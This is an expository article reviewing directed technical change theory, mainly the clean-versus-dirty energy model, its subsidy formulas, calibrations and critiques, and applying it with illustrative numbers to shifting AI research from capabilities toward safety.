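# Directed technical change theory as a model for steering AI research toward safety

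## What directed technical change is and why it is applied to AI safety

Directed technical change is the branch of growth economics that explains which technologies researchers choose to improve. The first models of research-driven growth contained one kind of innovation and explained how much research a society does. Models of directed technical change contain at least two kinds and explain how researchers divide their effort between them, which economists call the direction of innovation. Most applications concern wages, where new machines may help educated or uneducated workers, and climate policy, where researchers can improve clean or dirty energy. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is similarly divided between work that makes AI systems more capable and work that makes them less likely to cause harm, and both draw on the same scarce researchers and computer chips.

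### The forces that steer research

Suppose a car company has a thousand engineers who can work on either petrol engines or batteries. An improvement to the petrol engine earns a little on every petrol car sold, so if nine in ten buyers want petrol, most of the engineers will work on petrol. This is the market-size effect, which pulls research toward the technology with more users or more spending behind it. The price effect pulls research toward the scarcer technology. If electric cars are few and buyers bid up their price, anything that helps the company build more of them pays well, so engineers move to batteries. The productivity effect pulls research toward the more advanced technology. After a century of work, petrol engines have a large technology stock, meaning accumulated quality on which later research builds, so a one percent improvement to a petrol engine is worth more than a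 one percent improvement to a crude battery. The technology gap is the stock of the leading technology divided by the stock of the lagging one.

A review of the field by Hémous and Olsen (2021), *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, writes these forces as a single product. Let R be the expected reward for research in technology 1 divided by the reward in technology 2:

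R = (η₁/η₂) × (p₁/p₂)^(1/β) × (L₁/L₂) × (A₁/A₂)^δ

Here η is how often a researcher in each field succeeds, p is the price of each product, L is the number of workers who use each technology (the size of its market), and A is the technology stock. The constants are β, the weight of labour in production, and δ, which is at most one and falls below one when progress in one technology helps research in the other (a knowledge spillover). Researchers work on technology 1 when R is above one, on technology 2 when it is below one, and on both only when it equals one.

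The price term depends on the others, because a better technology increases output, which lowers the product's price. How far the price falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the relative use of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Inputs with an elasticity above one are substitutes, such as petrol and electric cars. Inputs with an elasticity below one are complements, such as cars and tyres, so a glut of cars makes tyres more valuable.

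Once Hémous and Olsen solve for the price, the technology gap enters R with the exponent (δσ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of workers. To illustrate, suppose technology 1 is four times as advanced as technology 2, with everything else equal and no spillovers (δ = 1). If σ is 2, research in technology 1 is twice as profitable as research in technology 2. If σ is 0.5, it is only a quarter as profitable, and researchers go to technology 2 without encouragement. Strong spillovers can also reverse the advantage of technology 1. If σ is 2 and δ is 0.3, research in technology 1 is only about three quarters as profitable as research in technology 2.

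When δσ is above one, the economy shows path dependence: past research in a technology makes further research in it more profitable. Except in knife-edge cases, all research then ends up in one technology. Nothing guarantees that it is the better one for society, because researchers respond to private profit and profit leaves out externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Pollution is the standard example. Research has an externality of its own, since an inventor makes later inventions possible and does not collect on them. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026)

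 reports a 2023 result of the economist Daron Acemoglu to this effect: externalities and uneven profit margins can hold the direction of innovation away from the social optimum.

### From wages to energy

John Hicks described the idea before economists modelled it mathematically. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), he wrote that a change in relative prices spurs invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". When labour becomes more expensive, for example, inventors look for machines that save labour. Acemoglu's *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014) traces the subject from this passage through the 1960s, when Charles Kennedy and others modelled firms as facing a trade-off in which faster progress of one kind meant slower progress of another. These models assumed that firms choose whatever cuts current costs fastest. Acemoglu finds that aim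 hard to justify, but the natural alternative, maximising profit over time, had no well-behaved solution with the methods then available. Growth theorists solved this problem around 1990 by treating inventors as separate businesses, each with a monopoly over its own machine.

Acemoglu then put several kinds of machine into such a model in a 1998 paper. The working-paper version, *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (1997), starts from a puzzle about American wages. Between 1940 and 1970 the relative supply of college graduates rose by 7.7 percentage points and their wage premium fell slightly, as one would expect. Between 1970 and 1990 the supply rose faster, by 11.6 points, but the premium went up. Acemoglu explains this with the market-size effect. More graduates meant a larger market for machines that graduates use, so inventors designed for that market, and the new machines raised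 the demand for graduates. On this account technology does not inherently favour the educated, and many nineteenth-century inventions replaced skilled artisans.

Abundance attracts invention here, whereas Hicks expected scarcity to do so. Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) combines both effects in one framework, where the elasticity of substitution determines the strength of each. The framework always predicts that when a group of workers becomes more plentiful, technology becomes more biased in its favour. It also makes a stronger prediction, that the group's relative wage ends up higher than before, but in the basic model this requires an elasticity above two. Acemoglu's lecture notes, *14.452 Economic Growth* (2024), place most estimates between 1.4 and 2. Some kinds of spillover lower the threshold, but the wage prediction remains less certain than the general claim that invention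 follows profit.

Environmental economists took up the theory in the 2000s, at first to study energy-saving inventions. The proposal that a temporary intervention could permanently redirect research comes from a 2012 model by Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous, which treated clean and dirty energy as substitutes. Hémous and Olsen explain that clean research starts at a disadvantage because a better part for a solar panel has a much smaller market than a better part for a fossil-fuel power plant.

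### Safety research and capabilities research

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to work faster or more cheaply. Safety research makes AI systems of a given capability less likely to cause serious harm. Its main parts, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), are alignment (trying to make a model's goals match what its developers want), interpretability (studying a model's inner workings) and model testing. Both kinds of research need compute, the specialised chips and electricity that run AI, and a chip being used for safety research can't also be training a stronger model or serving customers. The results of both kinds of research also accumulate. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard at every later level of capability. The hazard is the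 probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet.

The analogy with energy rests on who pays for an advance. Customers pay for a more capable model, but an advance that makes a catastrophe less likely also protects people who paid the developer nothing, including its rivals' customers. The developer earns only the private share, the fraction of the advance's social value that it can turn into income, so it has too little reason to do the research. Competition may worsen the problem because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, a fierce race draws both human and AI labour into capabilities research.

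The private share is above zero, however. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on a provider's AI model and bear costs when it proves unsafe. These firms will pay more for access to a safer model, so the provider profits from investing in safety, and competition among the firms generally raises that investment. This gives the provider a reason to prevent harm to paying customers, but much less reason to prevent a disaster whose victims are mostly bystanders.

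Solar power replaces coal power, whereas safety research leaves the AI system in place and changes how it behaves, so it is more like a filter on the chimney. Safety and capabilities may therefore be complements, and the arithmetic above shows how much that could change the formula's result. AI models can also do AI research, which strengthens the productivity effect in capabilities and might do the same for safety. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use models of any given level for safety work before stronger ones replace them.

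### Differential technological development

The proposal to steer research toward safety came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom rather than from economics. In 2002 he introduced differential technological development, which he defined as an effort to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. He reasoned that if a technology has large commercial potential and many independent powers could build it, someone probably will despite a ban, but it may still be possible to influence the order in which technologies arrive.

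Sandberg reviews past bans in *Differential Technology Development* and reaches a similar view. Bans tend to hold where a technology needs large, visible facilities and few people want it, and to fail where it is cheap to develop and the incentives are strong. Sandberg also explains that order matters because the technology that comes first attracts investment and users, sets standards and shapes the rules for whatever follows. These are sources of path dependence that the formula omits.

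Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. Opposition to nuclear power did not stop it everywhere, but it plausibly made some designs so expensive that nobody developed them. Nielsen's larger doubt is whether markets can support differential technological development. They can when a technology's dangers harm customers quickly and visibly. For example, three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year. The Comet never recovered, and other manufacturers rapidly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this feedback the safety loop. It works poorly when harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear, is spread thinly over many people or is hard to measure.

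Economists would propose a Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm a product does to others. Nielsen considers such taxes possible but notes that many real solutions came about in other ways, often through a mix of government action and open collaboration. The objection is serious for AI because setting the tax requires an estimate of the harm, and a catastrophe that has not happened provides none. A subsidy for safety research does not require that estimate, but someone must still decide which research qualifies, and safety work is hard to distinguish from capabilities work. This difficulty was already present in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which counted superintelligence and surveillance among the risk-reducing technologies. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) go further than Nielsen and attribute the problem to an economy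 oriented toward growth. They favour capping resources and treating AI as a commons, whereas directed technical change would adjust the rewards and let the market respond.

Nielsen also complains that differential technological development does not specify how strongly to favour the protective technologies. Economic models of directed technical change can help, because they predict how much research a subsidy or tax of a given size will shift and how long the support must continue.

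### Where the literature stands

A full model of this kind for AI safety does not yet seem to exist. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) studies the feedback by which AI speeds up AI research. In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, who wrote the paper, listed "incorporating directed technical change" among their future steps. Their models track algorithms, compute, data and labour, but not a separate stock of safety knowledge. In a rough calibration, each additional point on an index of AI capability raises research productivity by about 9 percent. They expect this figure to rise, and at 15 percent progress would accelerate without additional outside inputs.

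Directed technical change would explain the direction of research, which related papers either hold fixed or let a planner choose. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety progresses at a constant rate that neither can change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) has a regulator choose how compute is divided. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the allocation of compute among all its research roles to later work. The market-incentives paper comes closest to directed technical change in its treatment of profit, since its provider chooses how much to invest in safety based on what customers will pay.

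Applying the theory to AI safety means taking formulas developed to study wages and energy and asking whether their assumptions still hold. This raises three questions. How large a subsidy would make safety research as profitable as capabilities research? At what technology gap, or tipping point, would research keep flowing to safety without support? And would a temporary subsidy, tax or rule that shifts research toward safety have a lasting effect, or would researchers return to capabilities when it ended?

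## The clean and dirty technology model from climate economics

Economists have answered all three questions for energy. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) presents a model in which scientists choose whether to work on clean or dirty technology. It uses the model to derive how large a subsidy for clean research must be, how long it must last and when its effect continues after it ends. Many later papers extend the model or dispute it.

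### The set-up

The economy makes a single final good from a clean input, such as solar power, and a dirty input, such as coal power. The elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is ε. Workers produce each input with machines specific to it, and the average quality of a sector's machines is its technology stock. Producing the dirty input harms the environment, and no producer pays for the harm. The environment slowly repairs itself unless its quality falls to zero, after which it never recovers. Acemoglu and colleagues call this an environmental disaster.

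The model divides time into periods, which last five years in the numerical version. At the start of each period, every scientist chooses the clean or the dirty sector and is randomly assigned a machine there that no other scientist is working on. A scientist in sector j succeeds with probability ηj, and success multiplies the machine's quality by 1 + γ. The inventor then holds a patent for one period and charges a monopoly price. When the patent lapses, later inventors can build on the better machine without paying for it.

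If a share sj of all scientists works in sector j, its technology stock A grows as follows:

Aj (this period) = (1 + γηj sj) × Aj (last period)

A sector's technology improves only if scientists work in that sector. With the values that Acemoglu and colleagues choose, a sector that employs every scientist improves by 2 percent a year, or about 10 percent per period. The total number of scientists is fixed, so clean research can grow only by taking people from dirty research. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, warn that under this assumption a policy that promotes clean innovation also holds back dirty innovation and output growth.

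### Which sector pays better

Scientists go where they expect the larger profit. The expected profit from clean research (Πc) divided by the expected profit from dirty research (Πd) is

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

where p is the price of each input, L is the number of workers who produce it, A is last period's technology stock and α is the share of income that goes to machines. After the success rates come the price effect, the market-size effect and the productivity effect, as in Hémous and Olsen's formula. The difference is that workers can now change sectors. A graduate stays a graduate when wages change, but an energy worker can leave a coal plant for a solar farm.

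Each of the three terms depends on the technology stocks. Because better machines make their product cheaper, the price effect equals Ad/Ac, which cancels the productivity effect except for a correction for progress during the current period. The market-size effect therefore determines the direction of research. When the inputs are substitutes, workers move to the sector with the better machines, making it the larger market for the next invention.

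Combining the terms gives the reduced form:

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × [(1 + γηc sc)/(1 + γηd sd)]^(−φ−1) × (Ac/Ad)^(−φ), with φ = (1 − α)(1 − ε)

The term in square brackets corrects for current progress. Since φ is negative for substitutes, it is easier to use k = −φ = (1 − α)(ε − 1), which measures how strongly a technological lead attracts research. Suppose dirty technology is twice as advanced as clean technology, machines earn a third of income, and both kinds of research are equally likely to succeed. Without the correction, clean research is about 40 percent as profitable as dirty research if the elasticity ε is 3, and less than 2 percent as profitable if it is 10. If the elasticity is 0.5, clean research is about 26 percent more profitable, even though clean technology is behind.

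### When a temporary subsidy is enough

If the inputs are substitutes, dirty technology starts well ahead, and the government does nothing, every scientist works in the dirty sector. Dirty technology's lead then grows, which makes dirty research even more attractive. Dirty production grows without limit, so a disaster is certain. It also comes sooner than it would if scientists were assigned to the sectors at random, because some of them would then be improving clean technology. But because scientists follow profit, a subsidy for clean research can also draw them into the clean sector.

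A large enough subsidy on the profits from clean research moves all scientists to the clean sector. Dirty technology then stops improving while clean technology catches up. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy, so the government can withdraw it. This holds whenever the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs is above one.

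A temporary subsidy for clean research may still not save the environment, because clean progress makes the whole economy richer, and a richer economy may use more of the dirty input as well. In the long run, dirty production grows in line with the clean technology stock raised to the power α + φ. That power is zero or negative if the elasticity of substitution is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when machines earn a third of income. Acemoglu and colleagues call such inputs strong substitutes. With strong substitutes, a temporary subsidy prevents disaster if the environment starts in good enough condition to survive the transition. With weak substitutes, whose elasticity is between 1 and 1.5, scientists stay in clean research after the subsidy ends, but pollution keeps growing and only a permanent policy can avert disaster. At an elasticity of 1.2, for example, clean progress of 2 percent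 a year raises dirty production by about 0.4 percent a year.

If the inputs are complements, scientists move to the less advanced clean sector on their own. Once it has caught up, a share ηd/(ηc + ηd) of them stays in clean research and the rest work in dirty research, so both stocks grow at the same rate. A temporary subsidy does not change this long-run split. It pushes clean technology ahead, which makes dirty research more profitable, so scientists return to it when the subsidy ends. Because growth requires more of both inputs, society can avoid disaster only by giving up growth.

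Energy-saving research is a milder example of the same pattern, because energy complements labour and capital. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a 2021 model by Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson in which energy-saving progress took off with the oil shocks of the 1970s, when expensive energy made saving it profitable. Hassler and colleagues find no systematic error in how the market divides research. According to Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, a carbon price can provide most of the incentive needed here, whereas a switch from fossil fuels to clean energy also needs research subsidies.

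### Research that makes a dirty technology cleaner

Clean energy replaces dirty energy in the main model. Acemoglu and colleagues also analyse a version with only one kind of machine, in which scientists either raise its productivity or reduce its pollution. A subsidy for pollution-reducing research can still prevent disaster, but it lowers long-run growth by taking scientists away from work on productivity. The subsidy must also be permanent, because pollution-reducing research complements the dirty technology and so never builds up a competing technology that could take over the market.

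They also consider inventions that would reduce pollution worldwide or help the environment recover, such as geoengineering. Everyone benefits from such an invention and nobody can charge for it, so no scientist works on it without government support.

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous combine the two approaches by dividing dirty research into work that saves fuel and work that improves dirty technology in other ways. The two kinds of work complement each other, so research within the dirty sector stays balanced, but the choice between clean and dirty research remains path dependent. Fuel-saving inventions may reduce emissions, but they also make the dirty input cheaper, so people use more of it and emissions may rise instead.

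A partial improvement can also delay the full solution. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a 2021 study of the American shale gas boom by Acemoglu, Aghion, Barrage and Hémous. Cheap natural gas displaced coal, which pollutes more, so emissions fell at first. But cheap gas also enlarged the market for better fossil-fuel power plants and drew research away from clean energy. The study predicts that the boom will eventually raise emissions above what they would have been without it.

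### How large and how long

Let G be the technology gap, Ad/Ac. Acemoglu and colleagues give the minimum subsidy in a footnote. Written in terms of k, the subsidy rate q, as a proportion of the profit from clean research, must satisfy

q > (ηd/ηc) × (1 + γηd)^(k−1) × G^k − 1, if k is at least 1

q ≥ (ηd/ηc) × (1 + γηc)^(1−k) × G^k − 1, if k is below 1

A second footnote gives the minimum duration. The subsidy must continue until the technology stocks pass the tipping point:

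Ac/Ad > (ηd/ηc)^(1/k) × (1 + γηd)^((k−1)/k), if k is at least 1

Ac/Ad ≥ (ηd/ηc)^(1/k) × (1 + γηc)^((1−k)/k), if k is below 1

Nobody can observe the gap directly, but in the model it can be calculated from market shares, since Yc/Yd = (Ac/Ad)^((1−α)ε), where Y is the output of each input. Suppose dirty output is six times clean output, there is no carbon tax, both kinds of research succeed equally often and machines earn a third of income. If the elasticity is 3, dirty technology must be about 2.4 times as advanced as clean technology. The subsidy then starts at about 240 percent of clean research profits, falls to about 80 percent after 25 years and ends after 50 years. By then clean technology is about 6 percent ahead, just past the tipping point of about 2 percent. If the elasticity is 10, the same market shares imply a gap of only 1.3, because buyers switch away from even a slightly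 worse product. The subsidy then lasts 20 years and ends when clean technology is about 12 percent ahead, past a tipping point of about 8 percent.

If the government in the first example waits ten years while dirty research continues, it needs a larger and longer subsidy, which starts at about 340 percent and lasts 60 years. Delay also prolongs the slow growth that follows the switch to clean research. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this slowdown as the number of periods the economy needs after the switch to grow as much as it would have grown in one period without it. In the example, that takes three periods at either elasticity if there is no delay. After a ten-year delay, it takes four periods at an elasticity of 3 and five at an elasticity of 10. Delay slows growth more when the technologies are closer substitutes, because the economy then relies mainly on the better technology and gains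 little from clean progress until clean technology has caught up.

The formulas have two cases because scientists' choices can depend on one another. When k is above 1, each scientist who joins the clean sector makes clean research more profitable for the rest, since faster clean progress enlarges the clean market within the same period. The same subsidy may then leave everyone in dirty research or move everyone to clean research, depending on what scientists expect the others to do. The footnote's formula gives a subsidy large enough to persuade even a scientist who expects nobody else to move. In the example above, with an elasticity of 10, this subsidy is about 710 percent at the start, but about 210 percent is enough if all scientists expect the others to be in clean research. With an elasticity of 3, the two figures are 240 and 220 percent.

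Wiskich (2019), in *A comment on innovation in The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, objects that the model does not determine which outcome will occur. Wiskich treats the smaller subsidy as a lower bound and proposes as an upper bound the subsidy at which scientists who could coordinate would choose clean research together. The upper bound is about 25 percent above the lower one in a simulation with an elasticity of 10, but the difference is negligible at an elasticity of 3. The largest possible subsidy seems excessive to Wiskich because a government determined to change the energy system could do so for less. That is plausible if the government can convince scientists that their colleagues will move to clean research, but less so otherwise.

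### The calibration

Acemoglu and colleagues fit the model to world energy production from 2002 to 2006, with fossil fuels as the dirty input, and define disaster as 6°C of warming. They compare elasticities of 3 and 10 rather than estimating the value, and most later estimates are closer to 3. They also compare two discount rates, which express how much less people value a benefit for each year of delay. The 0.1 percent rate comes from Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics, and the 1.5 percent rate from the economist William Nordhaus.

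With an elasticity of 10, the best policy moves all research to clean technology immediately at either discount rate, and the clean input makes up 90 percent of input production within 30 years. With an elasticity of 3 and the lower discount rate, research also switches immediately, but the clean input takes over a century to reach 90 percent. With an elasticity of 3 and the higher discount rate, research switches only around year 50. The carbon tax, though temporary, then rises for more than 185 years, and the temperature rises for about 300 years and peaks close to the disaster level.

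The table shows the percentage by which departing from the best policy reduces consumption. The last row contains Wiskich's lower and upper estimates for a carbon tax without a research subsidy.

| Departure from the best policy | Elasticity 10, discount rate 0.1% | Elasticity 10, discount rate 1.5% | Elasticity 3, discount rate 0.1% | Elasticity 3, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year delay | 8.50 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
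| Twenty-year delay | 13.37 | 0.73 | 3.88 | 0.10 |
| Thirty-year delay | 16.49 | 0.79 | 5.52 | 0.20 |
| Carbon tax only, as published | 1.02 | 1.66 | 1.92 | 3.15 |
| Carbon tax only, Wiskich | 0.22–0.53 | 0.37–0.89 | 1.65–1.72 | 1.30–1.54 |

The 8.5 percent loss from a ten-year delay is the largest of the four ten-year figures and about two hundred times the smallest. Delay causes almost no loss in the last column because the best policy there doesn't redirect research for about 50 years anyway. The case for acting early depends heavily on the elasticity and the discount rate, even though research eventually moves to clean technology in every version of the calibration.

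### Why a tax and a subsidy work better together

A carbon tax at rate τ multiplies the relative profit from clean research by (1 + τ)^ε, and a subsidy at rate q multiplies it by 1 + q, so either can redirect research. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 3, a tax of about 50 percent would have the same effect on scientists as the 240 percent subsidy. But the tax would also raise the price of most of the energy people use while the clean alternative is still expensive. The subsidy redirects scientists without changing the price of energy. It does not reduce current emissions, so the best policy combines it with a moderate tax.

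Two separate market failures lie behind this result: pollution and the unpaid help that each invention gives to later ones. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a planner would compare the benefits of clean and dirty research over all future periods, whereas scientists compare profits over the single period of a patent. (A third failure, monopoly pricing of machines, calls for a separate subsidy that applies to both sectors.)

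Clean and dirty inventors both ignore the future, but Dechezleprêtre and Hémous argue that clean research in particular needs a subsidy because the future matters more for clean technology. If the economy is going to abandon fossil fuels, a better gas turbine delivers most of its benefits soon, while a better solar panel delivers most of its benefits later, when the market is larger and other inventors have improved the panel further. Ignoring the future therefore biases scientists against clean research, even if a carbon tax fully covers the damage from pollution.

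In the calibration with an elasticity of 10 and a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the carbon tax must start 40 times higher without a research subsidy. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of using both instruments because, as Wiskich points out, Acemoglu and colleagues assume the easier coordination outcome when both are available and the harder one when the government has only a tax. Wiskich also finds an apparent programming error in the last published figure for a tax alone, which should be 1.78 percent instead of 3.15. With consistent assumptions, the loss from relying on a tax alone shrinks considerably at an elasticity of 10 but still exceeds 1 percent of consumption at an elasticity of 3, where most estimates lie.

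The model also makes subsidies look better than they would in practice, because the government funds them with a lump-sum tax. Such a tax takes the same amount from people whatever they do, so it does not discourage work or investment. *A Comment on the Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Greaker and Heggedal, 2012) adds that the government in the model already knows which clean technologies to support. A carbon tax doesn't require this knowledge, because it favours whatever reduces emissions most cheaply. *Optimal climate policy with directed technical change, extensive margins and decreasing substitutability* (Wiskich, 2019) lets workers move between energy and the rest of the economy, which lowers the cost of cutting emissions by more than a factor of ten and makes taxes more attractive relative to subsidies.

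### Do longer patents remove the need for a subsidy?

Greaker and Heggedal mainly object to the one-period patent. American patents last 20 years, and models of directed technical change usually let patents last until someone invents something better. An inventor with a long patent cares about future carbon taxes as well as the current one. If the tax will rise, a clean invention is worth more today, and scientists may switch to clean research without a subsidy.

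Greaker and Heggedal added long-lived patents to the 2012 model and reran it with the original parameters. With an elasticity of 10 and a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the optimal carbon tax rises for about 150 years, and clean research is more profitable than dirty research from the first period without any subsidy. With an elasticity of 3, clean technology starts further behind and a temporary research subsidy is still necessary. Inventors in the active sector also face the risk that a rival will soon make their machine obsolete, which inventors in the abandoned sector don't face. This discourages scientists from joining the clean sector just when it would be best for society if they all worked there.

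Dechezleprêtre and Hémous reply with an extreme case in which patents last forever and each new inventor compensates the previous one for lost profits. Inventors still earn nothing for making later improvements possible, so the bias against clean research remains. Two of the original critics have since moved closer to this view. In *Environmental Policy and the Direction of Technical Change* (2018), Greaker, Heggedal and Rosendahl allow for future carbon taxes and decreasing returns to research, and conclude that governments should prioritize clean research. When most researchers work on clean technology, spillovers between inventions and the risk of replacement are both greatest in that field, so inventors there capture less of the value they create.

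Patent length also affects how research subsidies should change over time. *Linking Environmental and Innovation Policy* finds that the best research subsidy is constant if patents never expire. If they do expire, it should start high and fall as the environmental problem matures.

A future tax can redirect research only if inventors expect governments to impose it. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous mention a 2019 paper by Acemoglu and Rafey about governments that can't commit to their later policies. Under such governments, an advance in geoengineering makes a high future carbon tax less likely, which reduces clean innovation now and can increase emissions. A research subsidy paid today depends less on promises about future policy, which is an advantage where policy changes often.

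### Scientists and equipment that can't switch overnight

In the 2012 model, all scientists can leave dirty research within one five-year period. Nowzohour (2021), in *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?*, assumes that newcomers to clean research are less likely to succeed at first, especially when many arrive together. For example, a specialist in combustion engines has to learn about batteries, and a new company may struggle to find investors.

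Even a small cost of this kind can undo the policy. The subsidy and tax in the 2012 model make clean research only just profitable enough, so any extra obstacle keeps scientists in the dirty sector. The technology gap then widens, which makes the same policy even less adequate in the next period, and the economy ends in disaster. A higher tax and subsidy prevent this, and research then moves to the clean sector over about 15 years instead of five. Nowzohour concludes that governments should err on the side of doing too much. The argument applies to any policy that relies on a tipping point, because an intervention that stops just short of it incurs most of the cost without the lasting effect.

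*Directed Technical Change With Capital-Embodied Technologies* (Lennox and Witajewski, 2014) models technology as built into long-lived assets such as power stations. New inventions make existing equipment obsolete, which is expensive, so the economy changes even more slowly, and the best subsidies for clean research are higher and last longer.

How knowledge accumulates can matter even more. In the 2012 model, progress in one sector does not help the other. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous show that when it does, path dependence can disappear. In terms of k and the spillover constant δ from Hémous and Olsen's formula, path dependence survives only if k is greater than 1 − δ. With an elasticity of 3, k is about 1.3, so path dependence survives even the strongest spillovers they allow (δ = 0). With an elasticity of 2, k is about 0.67, and path dependence disappears if δ is below about a third. In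 that case, research returns to a balance between the two sectors after a temporary subsidy. Nowzohour also cites a 2015 paper by Mattauch, Creutzig and Edenhofer that replaces deliberate research with learning by doing, where producers improve a technology by using it. The best policy in that version is permanent.

### The "incorporeal" economy

Pottier, Hourcade and Espagne (2014), in *Modelling the redirection of technical change*, reject the approach more broadly. They argue that a model with two inputs and one pool of scientists is easy to solve but describes an "incorporeal" economy, without the physical detail that determines how quickly energy systems can change. They consider the model's values for the elasticity, the productivity of researchers and the absorption of carbon by oceans and forests unrealistic, and the outlook is more pessimistic with values they find more realistic.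 They also dispute the conclusion Acemoglu and colleagues draw from their own numbers, since even research subsidies do not make an ambitious climate policy cheap during the transition.

Nowzohour replies that Acemoglu and colleagues discuss at length how much the results depend on the parameters, and that the critics used their own values. This is a fair defence of the theory but not of the calibration. The prediction of a cheap transition within a few decades requires an elasticity of 10, while the logic of market size and path dependence does not. More recently, Hémous (2024), in *Green Innovation*, defends the general claim without relying on these numbers. Earlier climate models took technological progress as given, so the most important policy question was often how to set the carbon price. Hémous argues that evidence that innovation responds to policy has changed this, and that governments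 must now consider how each policy affects innovation. Differences in the direction of technology also explain much of the variation in carbon dioxide emissions per person between otherwise similar countries.

### A slower transition

The most detailed successor to the 2012 model, *Transition to Clean Technology* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), adds some of the detail that critics found missing. Its model represents individual firms and is estimated with data from the American energy sector. Each product has its own clean and dirty technology, so clean technology can be ahead for one product and behind for another. Most inventions are incremental and improve either the clean or the dirty version. A radical invention builds on whichever version is ahead, so a clean inventor can sometimes build on a century of progress in fossil fuels.

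Dechezleprêtre and Hémous explain that these radical inventions weaken path dependence but don't eliminate it. Fossil fuels also become more expensive as they run out, so research eventually turns to clean technology even without a policy, though too late to avoid serious climate damage. The 2012 paper has a similar result for exhaustible fuels, but the switch may not happen in time if fuel owners raise prices slowly, as they do when interest rates are low.

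The best policy in the 2016 model again combines a carbon tax with large research subsidies. It redirects research quickly, but the full transition is usually slow. According to a VoxEU article on the model, a tax alone is a poor substitute for the subsidies because a tax high enough to redirect research would also force production onto clean technology while that technology is still expensive. Relying on a tax alone causes a loss equivalent to 1.9 percent of consumption every year, according to MIT News. This is close to the corrected 2012 figures for an elasticity of 3, although the two models differ in structure and data.

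### When only some countries act

In the models above, a single government sets policy for the whole economy. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), the working-paper version of the 2012 model, also includes a variant with two groups of countries, the North and the South. In that variant, regulation in the North alone may prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes.

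Later models of the same kind are less reassuring about taxes. In several reviewed by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, a carbon tax in the North moves dirty production to the South. This expands the South's market for dirty technology, so its researchers may work on dirty technology too, which cancels part of the tax's benefit. In a 2016 model, Hémous compares the tax with a Northern policy that supports clean research directly. Under that policy, the North becomes better at making energy-intensive goods cleanly and exports more of them, so the South produces fewer with dirty energy. If knowledge crosses borders easily enough, Southern researchers may also switch to clean technology without a policy of their own.

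## Putting safety and capabilities research into the model

Applying the energy model to AI requires deciding what the clean input represents. Safety research might develop a less dangerous kind of AI that can take over the market, as solar power can replace coal. It might improve a component that every useful AI system needs. Or it might reduce harm to people other than the customer, like a filter on a chimney. Under the same formulas, whether a temporary shift toward safety would last depends heavily on which case applies.

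The AI figures below come from putting illustrative numbers into published formulas. Nobody has yet measured the elasticity of substitution, the technology gap or the private share for AI. In the AI version of the model, scientists become researchers with their compute, machines become AI systems, workers become the people who use those systems, and pollution becomes the hazard. Progress is also much faster than in the energy calibration. A technology stock doubles in any period when all researchers work on it, and a period might be a year or less.

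### A safer kind of AI that competes with a riskier one

Suppose developers can build two kinds of AI that do similar work for customers, and one is less likely to cause a catastrophe. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions possible candidates for the safer kind among its open research questions. These are advanced systems that are non-agentic (they do not pursue goals of their own) or myopic (they ignore distant consequences). If such a system could do most of what an ordinary AI agent does, the two would be substitutes, and customers would switch between them according to price and quality.

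Let the elasticity of substitution be 3 and let machines earn a third of income, as in the energy example, so that k is 4/3. Both kinds of research succeed equally often, and the riskier approach starts out ten times as advanced. The formula that Acemoglu and colleagues give for the minimum subsidy then becomes

q > 2^(1/3) × G^(4/3) − 1

where G is the technology gap and q is the subsidy as a multiple of the profits from safer research. The table follows the subsidy until it is no longer necessary. It also shows the smaller subsidy that is enough if all researchers expect one another to move, and the tax on the riskier approach that would have the same effect as the full subsidy.

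| Period | Gap at the start | Minimum subsidy | Minimum if researchers expect others to move | Equivalent tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26.1 | 16.1 | 200% |
| 2 | 5 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 121% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 62% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.625 | none | none | none |

The government must therefore start by paying researchers 26 times what they earn from the market, but it can stop after four periods. By then the safer approach is 1.6 times as advanced as the riskier one, past the tipping point of about 1.19.

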